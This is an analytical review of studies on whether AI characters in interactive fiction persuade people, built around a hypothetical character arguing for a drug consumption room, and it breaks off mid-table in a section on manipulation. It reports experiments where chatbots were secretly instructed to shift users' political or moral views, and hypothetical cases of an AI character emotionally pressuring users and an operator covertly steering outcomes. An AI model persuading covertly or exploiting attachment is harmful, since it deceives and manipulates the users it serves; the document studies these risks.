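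The players didn't report any attitudes, and it isn't clear whether the extra load would make them easier or harder to persuade. It could break their absorption, as hunting for difficult words did in the last of Green and Brock's experiments, where it also made the story less persuasive. But unlike someone hunting for words, a player working out what to say to Marta is still thinking about her. Composing a reply may also leave the player less attention for counterarguing, which would help the persuader.

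A story that takes effort may also be harder to follow. *GELLI* (2026) compared an AI-generated story world for language learners with videos. The learners felt more present in the interactive world and more emotionally involved, but they paid no more attention to it and understood the story less well. None of the measures of presence or involvement predicted how many words they learned. Similarly, a user could love an interactive story and still miss its implied message about drug policy.

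### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how an interactive story with an AI character and a fixed text of the same story affect attitudes. The existing studies each vary something else as well.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What else differed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, science funding | Co-written story and vignette | Plot, personal details | 0.16 SD for co-writing |
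| Ashkinaze and colleagues, satellites | Co-written story and vignette | Plot, personal details | 0.54 SD for co-writing |
| Alavi and colleagues | AI-written game and essay | Fictional plot, length | No reliable difference |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Two chatbots and official text | Choice of arguments | One chatbot similar to the text, the other worse |
| Walter | Chatbot and list of arguments | Wording, order | No reliable difference |
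| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Chatbot and 200-word message | Length, amount of content | 2.9 to 3.6 points for the chatbot |
| Hsu and colleagues | AI characters and scripted characters | Typing or menus | Not measured |

The large advantage for satellites comes from a system without a character, and the game that did have characters did no better than an essay. Other studies are only partly comparable. *Chatbot ads with a human touch* varied interactivity and storytelling separately in chatbot advertisements for 414 people. More interactive messages improved opinions of the advertisement, and stories helped by transporting people into the narrative, but liking an advertisement is very different from changing one's mind about a public issue. Users play a refugee in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) and a worker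 in a stigmatised job in *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025), so both studies mainly test the effect of taking on a role.

*Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* used a design that could also provide a proper test of effects on attitudes. Some people chose their way through a branching story. Two groups of yoked controls followed those people's paths, one making choices that the program ignored and the other making none.

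If people who read a transcript of another user's conversation with Marta, an AI character, are persuaded less than people who talk to her, the reason could be that the readers took no part in the conversation, or that its details, such as a question about a cousin, came from someone else's life. To separate these explanations, the study would need a fourth group who read a finished story that the model had written about their own lives, with the same plot and arguments. If that story changed as many minds as the conversation did, the personal details would explain the difference, and a campaigner could leave out the conversation.

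## An AI in the role of a character: fiction, labels and voice

Even if talking to Marta changes more minds than reading about her, her character may have little to do with it, since a chatbot could make the same case for the consumption room without pretending to be a pharmacist. Giving the chatbot a character changes what the user knows or imagines about the speaker. Marta is an invented person, an AI writes her lines, and she speaks as someone on a particular side of the argument. She may also have an audible voice. Researchers have studied these features one at a time, mostly in experiments without a plot.

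### Knowing that an AI wrote the story

Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, gave people short stories by human authors and told some readers that an AI had written them. The others were told that the author was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956. In the first experiment, 325 people in Germany read about either a couple's final goodbye or a couple who oversleep on the day of their flight. Those who thought an AI had written the story were less transported into it, by 0.45 SD. In the second experiment, with 489 Americans, the gap was again 0.45 SD for stories about everyday life, but only 0.17 SD for science fiction, a difference that could be due to chance.

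Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers don't expect much of a goodbye scene by an author that has never felt anything, but may trust an AI to write about robots. They found no evidence that the effect was weaker among readers who liked AI.

The experiments may have exaggerated the effect of the AI label. The introduction to the AI author was longer than the one to the human, so it may have distracted participants more. The first experiment also excluded 71 of its 423 recruits because they couldn't remember who the author was supposed to be. Outside an experiment, people who overlook a label are presumably unaffected by it.

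In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three experiments comparing stories written by GPT-4 with human stories from earlier research and campaigns. The AI stories often matched the human ones in transportation and persuasion, and generally provoked less counterarguing. Telling readers that an AI had written a story reduced transportation and increased counterarguing.

Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between transportation and beliefs. If all of that correlation were causal, the 0.45 SD loss in transportation would weaken agreement with the story by roughly 0.12 SD (0.45 × 0.26). That is only a little over two points on the consumption-room scale, but about half the average effect of a film or broadcast story. Any extra counterarguing not caused by the lost transportation would weaken agreement further.

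These results may be out of date. Messingschlager and Appel finished their work before ChatGPT existed, and people who now talk to an AI every day may react differently to the label. Users of a character app have also chosen to talk to an AI, so the label can hardly surprise them.

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared unlabelled stories by students and ChatGPT. Each of 100 students had 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set subject, such as a creative saleswoman, and ChatGPT wrote on the same 100 subjects. Another 380 people read one story each, without hearing anything about AI. The students' stories were slightly more transporting, scoring 4.90 out of 7 against 4.65 for ChatGPT's, a difference of 0.21 SD (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.41). Readers found the two kinds equally enjoyable, original and thought-provoking. On average, they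 couldn't reliably tell which kind they had read, although frequent users of chatbots did better.

Personal pronouns made up 11.4 per cent of the students' words and 8.9 per cent of ChatGPT's. The gap was widest for "I", "me" and "my", at 2.8 per cent against 0.2 per cent. In a mediation analysis, pronouns accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point difference in transportation. But Appel and colleagues didn't vary the pronouns at random, and first-person stories differ from third-person ones in many other ways, including how much they reveal of the narrator's thoughts.

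This small disadvantage probably doesn't apply to AI characters today. GPT-3.5, now several generations old, wrote the stories in September 2023, and Appel and colleagues cite newer research in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. A character in a chat also says "I" all the time, but this may help less than it does in a short story, because the user sees events from across the counter rather than from Marta's point of view.

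The label may matter less for plain arguments than for stories. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reports a study in which naming AI as the source didn't seem to hinder persuasion. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes an experiment that hid the AI. All 322 participants believed they were chatting with a human, but half were talking to a fictional character run by Google's PaLM 2 model. As the headline suggests, the AI conversations could feel deeper than the human ones, but the experiment was about forming relationships and didn't test persuasion.

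### Chatbots as make-believe

Some philosophers, including Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter, think that people treat every chatbot as a fictional character, even without a notice telling them to. In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), Roberts begins by doubting that a chatbot has a mind, because feelings, perceptions and urges to act seem to depend on a living body, which a chatbot lacks. A person can still talk to it by imagining that someone is there, much as a reader imagines the people in a novel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, these fictions are new in that the user helps to create them and appears in them, and they can mix the real world with the imaginary one.

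The account makes sense of some otherwise puzzling behaviour. The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* notes that people confide in chatbots and feel warmly towards them, yet have few qualms about wiping their memory or switching them off. Readers can likewise cry over a character and then put the book back on the shelf.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends an earlier version, in which a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and have meaning only within the make-believe. People can still learn from them. When someone says that Lecce is on the heel of the Italian boot, the boot is a pretence, but it helps the listener find a real city. In the same way, a user who pretends that a chatbot is telling them when the pharmacy closes may learn the real closing time, though they may also learn a wrong one.

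Readers of a detective novel set in London usually know that the detective is invented and the city is real, and they can expect the author to have got the streets roughly right. A user talking to Marta has less to go on, because no author decided which of her claims about overdoses should match the real world.

Roberts warns that AI characters "may seem friendly and convincing, even if they are unreliable", and so persuade people of things that are false or unethical. Neuroscience News adds that their charming manner lowers "the user's critical guard". This could mean that people are less careful because they regard the conversation as fiction, or because they like the character. Roberts's argument is philosophical and includes no experiment, so the claim has to be judged on other evidence.

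There is little evidence that labeling a story as fiction makes people less guarded. Green and Brock's readers were not more persuaded when told that the story was fiction. Stories do provoke somewhat less counterarguing than other messages, but this doesn't show that the label has an effect, since stories can also be true. A fictional setting may even make people more careful about facts and figures, as it seemed to in the AI-written game about transport.

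None of these results comes from a long conversation with a character the user likes, so the second version could still be right. For a better test, researchers could give two groups the same conversation with Marta, tell one group that she is invented and the other that the AI speaks for a real pharmacist, and then ask both what objections came to mind.

*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that seeing chatbot use as make-believe offers some insight but doesn't resolve concerns about emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. Users can have real feelings about a character they know is invented, and someone else could exploit those feelings.

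### Talking to a political opponent

The largest set of experiments on an AI playing a type of person did not use a story. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) instructed chatbots to answer as a typical Republican or Democrat and let Americans from the other party question them. They call this synthetic contact, after the long-standing idea that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice. Their five studies included 3,960 people.

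| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608 Democrats and Republicans | The prospect of talking to an AI opponent or a human one | Less reluctance to talk to the AI (0.34 SD) |
| 2 | 500 Democrats and Republicans | Feelings before and after a ten-minute chat | Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100 (0.37 SD) |
| 3 | 679 Democrats | An AI Republican, a chatbot debating cats and dogs, and the game *Space Invaders* | Average warmth of 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 (differences of 0.58 and 0.59 SD) |
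| 4 | 1,069 Democrats and Republicans | An AI opponent and the cats-and-dogs chatbot | 67 per cent against 61 per cent chose to talk to a real opponent |
| 5 | 1,104 Democrats | The same, with a follow-up a week later | 0.46 SD more warmth straight away, 0.05 SD after a week (not reliable) |

The first study measured reluctance by having people choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period spent reflecting on their own death. After each choice, the computer lengthened or shortened the reflection until they disliked both options equally. They had to carry out their last choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly. On average, they disliked three minutes with a human opponent as much as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with an AI opponent as much as 5.1 minutes.

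An AI label puts readers off a love story, but it makes a political opponent easier to face, perhaps because an AI can't think badly of anyone. Lira Luttges and colleagues also cite research finding that people saw AI sources as less biased and less intent on persuading them. Someone who would never discuss drugs with the neighbours might therefore talk to Marta, which would give her a chance to persuade them.

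The conversations seem to have worked partly by correcting mistakes. In the second study, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. They thought the average Republican opposed such products, but the average Republican mildly favoured them. The AI Republican was a caricature, 0.61 SD less green than real Republicans. But it was closer to them than the Democrats' estimates were, so talking to it made those estimates more accurate. A caricature would probably mislead someone who already had a good idea of the other side's views.

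The researchers had another model rate what the chatbots said and how they said it, to see what set the AI opponents apart. The biggest difference was in statements that contradicted a stereotype of the other party, where the opponents averaged 2.8 out of 5 and the cats-and-dogs chatbots averaged 1.3. Friendliness and empathy differed less, and not always in the same direction. In the third study, the model rated the cats-and-dogs chatbot as slightly more empathetic than the AI Republican, although only the AI Republican made people warmer towards Republicans.

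This counts against the idea that a character persuades mainly by being charming. But the large difference in content is almost inevitable, because a chatbot debating cats and dogs has no reason to mention what Republicans think. To show what the role contributes, the studies would also need a chatbot that presents the same facts about Republicans without pretending to be one. If people are persuaded mainly by the information, that chatbot might do just as well, and so might a page of survey results.

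The change in feelings was also short-lived. A week after the fifth study, the difference in warmth had shrunk from 9.8 points to 1.0, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined this follow-up with one from the third study, they found a small remaining effect of 0.12 SD (0.02 to 0.23), mostly among the more extreme half of the participants. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

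The studies measured how people felt about their opponents and whether they would talk to one, but not whether people changed their own views on the environment or immigration. Even the immediate effect is therefore different from agreement. Similarly, after a conversation with Marta, an opponent of the consumption room might think its supporters are decent people and still plan to vote no.

### What playing the part adds

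Two other studies come closer to separating a role from the information that comes with it. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnvoy*, asked three Chinese students in Japan to discuss how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory. They then gave the discussion to a chatbot, GroupEnvoy, which spoke on the students' behalf. Seventeen Japanese students worked on the same problem in small groups. Nine consulted GroupEnvoy, and the other eight read a document with the same material.

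Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups and by 0.34 in the document groups. The chatbot groups also gained more confidence than the document groups that they understood the Chinese students' perspective. With so few people, neither difference was statistically reliable. Both sets of groups improved on most measures, but the study had no comparison group that did the planning task without the chatbot or the document, so the task itself may have helped.

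The interviews suggest that students who used GroupEnvoy thought more about how the Chinese students saw them, while readers of the document felt more sympathy for what the Chinese students had been through and were more interested in meeting them in future. GroupEnvoy spoke for three people at once, which made it hard to picture any of them as an individual, and some users relied on it instead of imagining the other side's view themselves. A single character with her own story, like Marta, might be easier to picture as an individual, but users could still rely on her in the same way.

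The other study, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested an AI playing a role without a conversation. GPT-4 wrote short political messages, some of them using the language and expressing the beliefs of a typical Democrat or Republican. Professional political consultants wrote others for comparison. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged.

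Playing a member of the reader's own party did not reliably change how persuasive GPT-4 was. Its messages in that role moved opinion 1.2 points more on a 100-point scale than its ordinary messages when they argued for a position, and 1.3 points less when they argued against one. The ordinary messages, written without a role, were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 and 2.4 points.

The model may not have played the role very well. Its messages never stated the intended party outright, and readers could identify it only 46 per cent of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged what each party's supporters believe, or reduced them to an off-putting stereotype. A character who says plainly who she is and shows it over an hour of conversation would be a stronger test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a persona improves a good argument,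 or that Marta would persuade pharmacists simply by talking like one.

### A character who changes her mind

Unlike a leaflet, a character can also be persuaded in front of the user. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan. One AI character tried to persuade them to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, it also tried to persuade a second AI character, Yuu, who began by raising doubts. Yuu was persuaded in the third of five rounds in two of these groups, and was never persuaded in the other. Some people also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

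The next table shows the change in people's answers about eating habits, on a five-point scale, minus the change among people who talked only to the persuader. The first two figures follow from the differences between groups that Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Yuu's part in the conversation | Difference from the persuader alone |
|---|---|
| Friendly chat first, then persuaded | 0.27 points more change (not reliable) |
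| No chat first, then persuaded | 0.16 points less change (not reliable) |
| Friendly chat first, never persuaded | 0.36 points less change |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that people conform to the second character, Yuu. People who had chatted with Yuu changed much more when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu stayed sceptical. But most of that gap arose because a sceptical Yuu made the persuader less effective. The study doesn't show that adding a character who is persuaded works better than using the persuader alone.

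Conformity is also only one possible explanation. The two conversations contained different arguments, because a sceptical Yuu kept giving people reasons to doubt the advice while a persuaded Yuu began to add reasons for following it. Participants had also practised judging whether a character had accepted an argument before the experiment, which may have made them pay unusual attention to Yuu's change of mind. And the first question was about how people usually ate, whereas the final one was about how they would like to eat in future. This would make everyone appear to change, although it shouldn't favour one group over another.

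Suppose a nurse makes the case for the room while Marta and the user both listen. If Marta has doubts like the user's and changes her mind when the nurse answers them, this might help persuade the user, especially if the two have become friends first. But when the user can argue back, Marta may side with the user and stay opposed. In that case, on Sasaki and Inaba's evidence, a campaigner would have done better to leave Marta out and let the nurse speak to the user alone.

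### Hearing the character speak

The AI characters in these experiments communicated in writing, and Sasaki and Inaba warn that a voice or an animated figure might change the results. Messingschlager and Appel describe studies from 2017 and 2019 in which robots telling stories aloud transported people less than human storytellers did, and disembodied voice assistants, like Alexa or Siri, transported them least. Those studies didn't compare speech with text, and synthetic voices have become far more natural since then.

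Spoken stories can clearly persuade people, since Rahmani and colleagues pooled only stories that people watched or heard. But they didn't compare watching or hearing a story with reading it.

Voice could make interactive fiction more or less persuasive. Speaking may take users less effort than typing, and a voice can convey fear faster than a written description. Listeners can't reread a doubtful claim of Marta's, so they have to interrupt her or let it pass. That might reduce counterarguing, but it might equally cause them to miss a good argument. Delays would also be more awkward in speech, because a friend who waits several seconds before every answer sounds evasive or unwell.

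A natural voice might also make it easier to forget that an AI is speaking. This could help Marta if the AI label holds people back from a story, but hurt her if the label is what makes an opponent willing to talk to her.

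## Lasting effects, real behaviour and repeated use

Most of the experiments so far measured opinions minutes after a single session. They can't test the fourth premise in the argument for concern, that the changes last and affect behaviour, and they don't cover the daily use that is common on character apps.

### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion in something close to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight:

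- 1,106 people kept the same chatbot.
- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
- 632 people kept the same chatbot, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

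Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) for the single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the effect of the covert argument could easily be zero.

The main obstacle was that the topic seldom came up. People in the covert group held about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of them. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned at all. The researchers then put an economic news story in everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share who had seen at least one mention to 60 per cent by the end. They had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and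 money, whereas abortion came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations.

The rarity of arguments only partly explains the tenfold gap, though. About half of the covert group encountered an argument for the side the chatbot was supposed to take, which accounts for a factor of two. Among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, about a fifth of 0.36 SD.

Some of the remaining difference is probably due to the effect fading, since many of the hints came weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation came just before its last questions. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering an argument was 0.14 SD, about twice as large. The remaining factor of about two and a half may be due to how little the chatbot said. Sentences mentioning basic income totalled about 54 words in a typical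 covert conversation and 212 in the open one. This breakdown is rough, because Velez and colleagues ran the 24-hour analysis after the fact, and people whose conversations offered a recent opening may differ from the others.

### Adding up the influence

These results suggest a simple way to think about the total influence of any persuader:

total influence = people reached × persuasive moments per person × effect of each moment × share of the effect that remains

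Suppose that the town voting on the drug consumption room has 10,000 adults. A general assistant has 2,500 users there, and its operator secretly tells it to mention the benefits of the room. A campaigner also puts Marta on a character app. If 3 per cent of adults use the app, as in Pew's survey of Americans, and one in ten of those users tries her, she has 30 players. The other numbers in the table are invented but consistent with the effects found so far.

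| | Assistant that drops hints | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,500 | 30 |
| Persuasive moments per person | 1 | 4 |
| Effect of each moment, on the 100-point scale | 1 point | 4 points |
| Share that remains on polling day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lasting change per person reached | 0.5 points | 8 points |
| Total change across the town | 1,250 points | 240 points |

Marta moves each player 16 times as far as the assistant moves each user, yet her total influence is about a fifth of the assistant's. To match it, she would need 156 players, more than half of the app's users in the town. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that, for AI in general, persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

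Marta's total is a high estimate because it assumes that every evening adds as much as the first. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. If Marta's later evenings added nothing, her total would fall to 60 points.

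### What a story could change

Fiction could alter all four numbers, but the frequency of persuasive moments is the easiest to change. An assistant has to wait for a user to mention money or drugs, whereas an author can put an unconscious stranger behind the shop so that the subject comes up every time someone plays. The plot also gives Marta a reason to keep talking about it.

It may also arouse less suspicion. Even with the sparse hints in the experiment, the covert group was 0.13 SD more inclined than people with the unmodified chatbot to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it, although they didn't use it any less during the eight weeks. Players expect a character to have opinions, so they might forgive Marta for hers, but they might also tire of a story that always returns to the same vote.

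How many people a character reaches depends partly on whoever runs the app. In the experiment, small changes to the home page and daily digest nearly doubled the share of people who came across the topic, and an operator could promote Marta in the same way. An ordinary user who writes a character can't do this and has to compete with every other character on the app.

An hour with Marta has room for much more than 54 words about the consumption room. But by staying in character, she may lose some of the advantage that AI has over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and elite competitive debaters argued with members of the public about British policy. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points out of 100, compared with about 8 for the debaters.

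When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, its effect fell to nearly 10 points, level with that of debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, more claims were associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

A believable pharmacist talks in short turns and doesn't recite 37 facts about overdoses. Among the human persuaders, warmth did not make up for a lack of facts. Those who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on information. A story about an invented woman could work differently from an anecdote in a debate, but these results give no reason to expect it to work better.

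### What is left after weeks and months

The final factor is how much of the change lasts. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. An earlier test on the same platform gives some idea of how much might last. People discussed social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The researchers then tracked participants' opinions for about nine weeks.

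In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Another chatbot held neutral conversations about four other acts. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

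In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. GPT-4o appealed to values each person had stated, such as fairness or respect for authority. The researchers surveyed participants again a week later.

The table compares the immediate effects with what remained of them later, both in these studies and in the policy debates of Hackenburg and colleagues. The estimates for Crabtree and colleagues are adjusted for differences between the groups and for dropout.

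| Study and outcome | Straight away | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues, attitudes | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD after a week (not reliable) |
| Crabtree and colleagues, intentions to act | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD after a week (not reliable) |
| Teng and colleagues, stricter judgments | 1.25 points out of 9 | 1.48 points after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient judgments | 0.50 points out of 9 | 0.67 points after two weeks |
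| Velez and colleagues, views on social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks, 0.03 SD after nine (not reliable) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The moral judgments are the exception. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance. Their chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, though the researchers report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. Only 26 people contributed to the comparison for stricter judgments, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

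Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded within a week, which fits their results for intentions better than their results for attitudes. The estimate for attitudes hardly changed, but it became too imprecise to distinguish from zero because more than half of the participants didn't come back.

In the two studies with the longest follow-ups, most of the effect disappeared within months. In a *Nature* study of voters, about a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost. The effects of films fade as well, and the warmth that people felt after talking to an AI political opponent had almost gone in a week. But the effects of AI conversations don't seem to fade faster than those of human ones. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders'.

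If the effect faded at the rate found in the social-media test, a player who moved 4 points towards supporting the consumption room would keep about 2.3 points after three weeks and 0.6 after nine. A campaigner would therefore want people to talk to Marta in the last few days before the vote, or to keep talking to her until then. Whether a story slows this decline is unknown, because none of these conversations was fiction.

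### From opinions to actions

The strongest evidence that an AI can change what people do comes from the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants had a typed conversation with Claude, with a canvasser, or with a chatbot about something unrelated. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

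Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

The donations were real money, but they were easy to give because people had only just earned the £1 and were asked to donate straight after the conversation. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The canvassers also had to type, which may not be how they work best, so the result doesn't show that an AI would outperform them on a doorstep.

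People may also act on what an AI tells them well after the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, 75 per cent of those who had a 20-minute discussion of a personal matter with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60 per cent for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. But these figures are self-reported, and some people may have already planned to do what the AI advised. The participants had also asked for advice, unlike a user who only wants a story.

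Changing an opinion and prompting an action may take different methods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action. In the donation experiment, they therefore told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve. Even if Marta wins the argument about drug policy, she might not get anyone to vote unless she also talks about voting, and perhaps about what one more vote could do.

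### Attachment and compliance

A user who plays with Marta every evening may grow fond of her. That could increase her influence by bringing the user back more often or by making the user more willing to do what she suggests. There is much better evidence for the first effect.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions and interest in the relationship, and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

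People who talked to the friendlier versions of the AI felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. Moderate friendliness had the strongest effects, and the friendliest version put some people off. People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The researchers classified 23 per cent of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less.

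The measure closest to compliance was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. Friendliness raised it by only 2.7 points. The subject mattered more, since people who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who talked about politics. A story that draws on the user's own troubles might therefore encourage reliance more than a friendly character would.

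A month with the friendlier versions did change one belief, making people about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect. This belief is about AI itself, and the friendlier versions had spent the month behaving as if they had feelings, so the result doesn't show that a fond user would also adopt a character's opinions about drugs.

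In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to take its advice, though closeness rose about twice as fast. They also came to see it as more competent and more useful, and either change could explain why they became more willing to take its advice, even if feeling closer had no effect.

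Some participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions or knew their answers to a long questionnaire. Neither feature made people feel closer to it, but memory may have made them slightly more compliant. At the end, everyone did a task in which the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 SD), but no more of the impossible ones. This was the only sign of greater compliance, and it came from an exploratory analysis.

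Two other results give little support to the idea that a bond makes people easier to persuade. In the basic-income experiment, covert argument moved people who already trusted the chatbot by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD, a difference that could be due to chance. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, and their convictions changed little. People who trusted AI more reported a greater change of opinion, but trusting a source isn't the same as being attached to it, and the researchers didn't vary trust at random.

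Evidence from a real character app covers how much people use it, not whether they do what its characters say. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had made the app a larger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely to still be using it. Using it mainly for companionship did not predict who stayed, but it did predict heavier use later. Nearly two-thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey, so these patterns may not hold for everyone.

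On this evidence, attachment mainly gives a character more chances to persuade. A user who likes Marta talks to her on more evenings, so she can bring up the vote more often, but the user probably isn't much easier to convince on any one evening.

Heavy users may also hear fewer opposing views. Zhang and colleagues found that more engaged users spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The study can't show which came first, since lonely people may turn to the app. Either way, a heavy user who hears Marta's case for the consumption room may have fewer friends around to argue against it.

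## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

How much Marta influences people doesn't determine whether she manipulates them. A novel can change a reader's politics for life without being manipulative, and a lie told to sell a medicine is manipulative even if few people believe it.

Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and most have ordinary conversation or advertising in mind. Fiction is harder to judge, because people start a story hoping it will mislead, frighten and move them.

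### Four accounts and four cases

On one account, manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version of this for the internet, in which a manipulator covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This account explains why people feel used when they discover the manipulation. But some manipulation is open, as when a man tells his sister that moving abroad will break their mother's heart.

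Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without giving them reasons to consider. But soft music in a restaurant does that too, and hardly anyone objects to it. Moti Gorin has also pointed out that a manipulator can offer good reasons, chosen only because they serve some other end.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, fear out of proportion to the danger, or guilt about something that isn't their fault. He has extended the idea to pressure that makes people act against their own better judgement. His account covers the man and his sister, but it requires somebody who is trying to cause the mistake, so it is hard to apply when a language model writes the lines.

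Manipulation might instead consist of exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or grief. A good nurse and a con artist may both notice that a patient is lonely, so this account needs an explanation of why the con artist's use of that loneliness is wrong. The usual answer is that he benefits by harming the patient.

Four cases show where the accounts come apart:

- Viktor, a landlord in Marta's town, tells Jo that the nurse at the drug consumption room sells heroin on the side. The user believes him until the last chapter.
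- Marta, whom the user has known for months, recommends a real brand of sleeping tablets. The manufacturer pays the app for this.
- The user says goodnight, and Marta begs them not to leave her alone in the shop.
- The company behind the app supports consumption rooms. It has secretly told the model to make every version of the story end well for the room.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Exploiting weakness |
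|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor lies | Only within the story | No | Only within the story | No |
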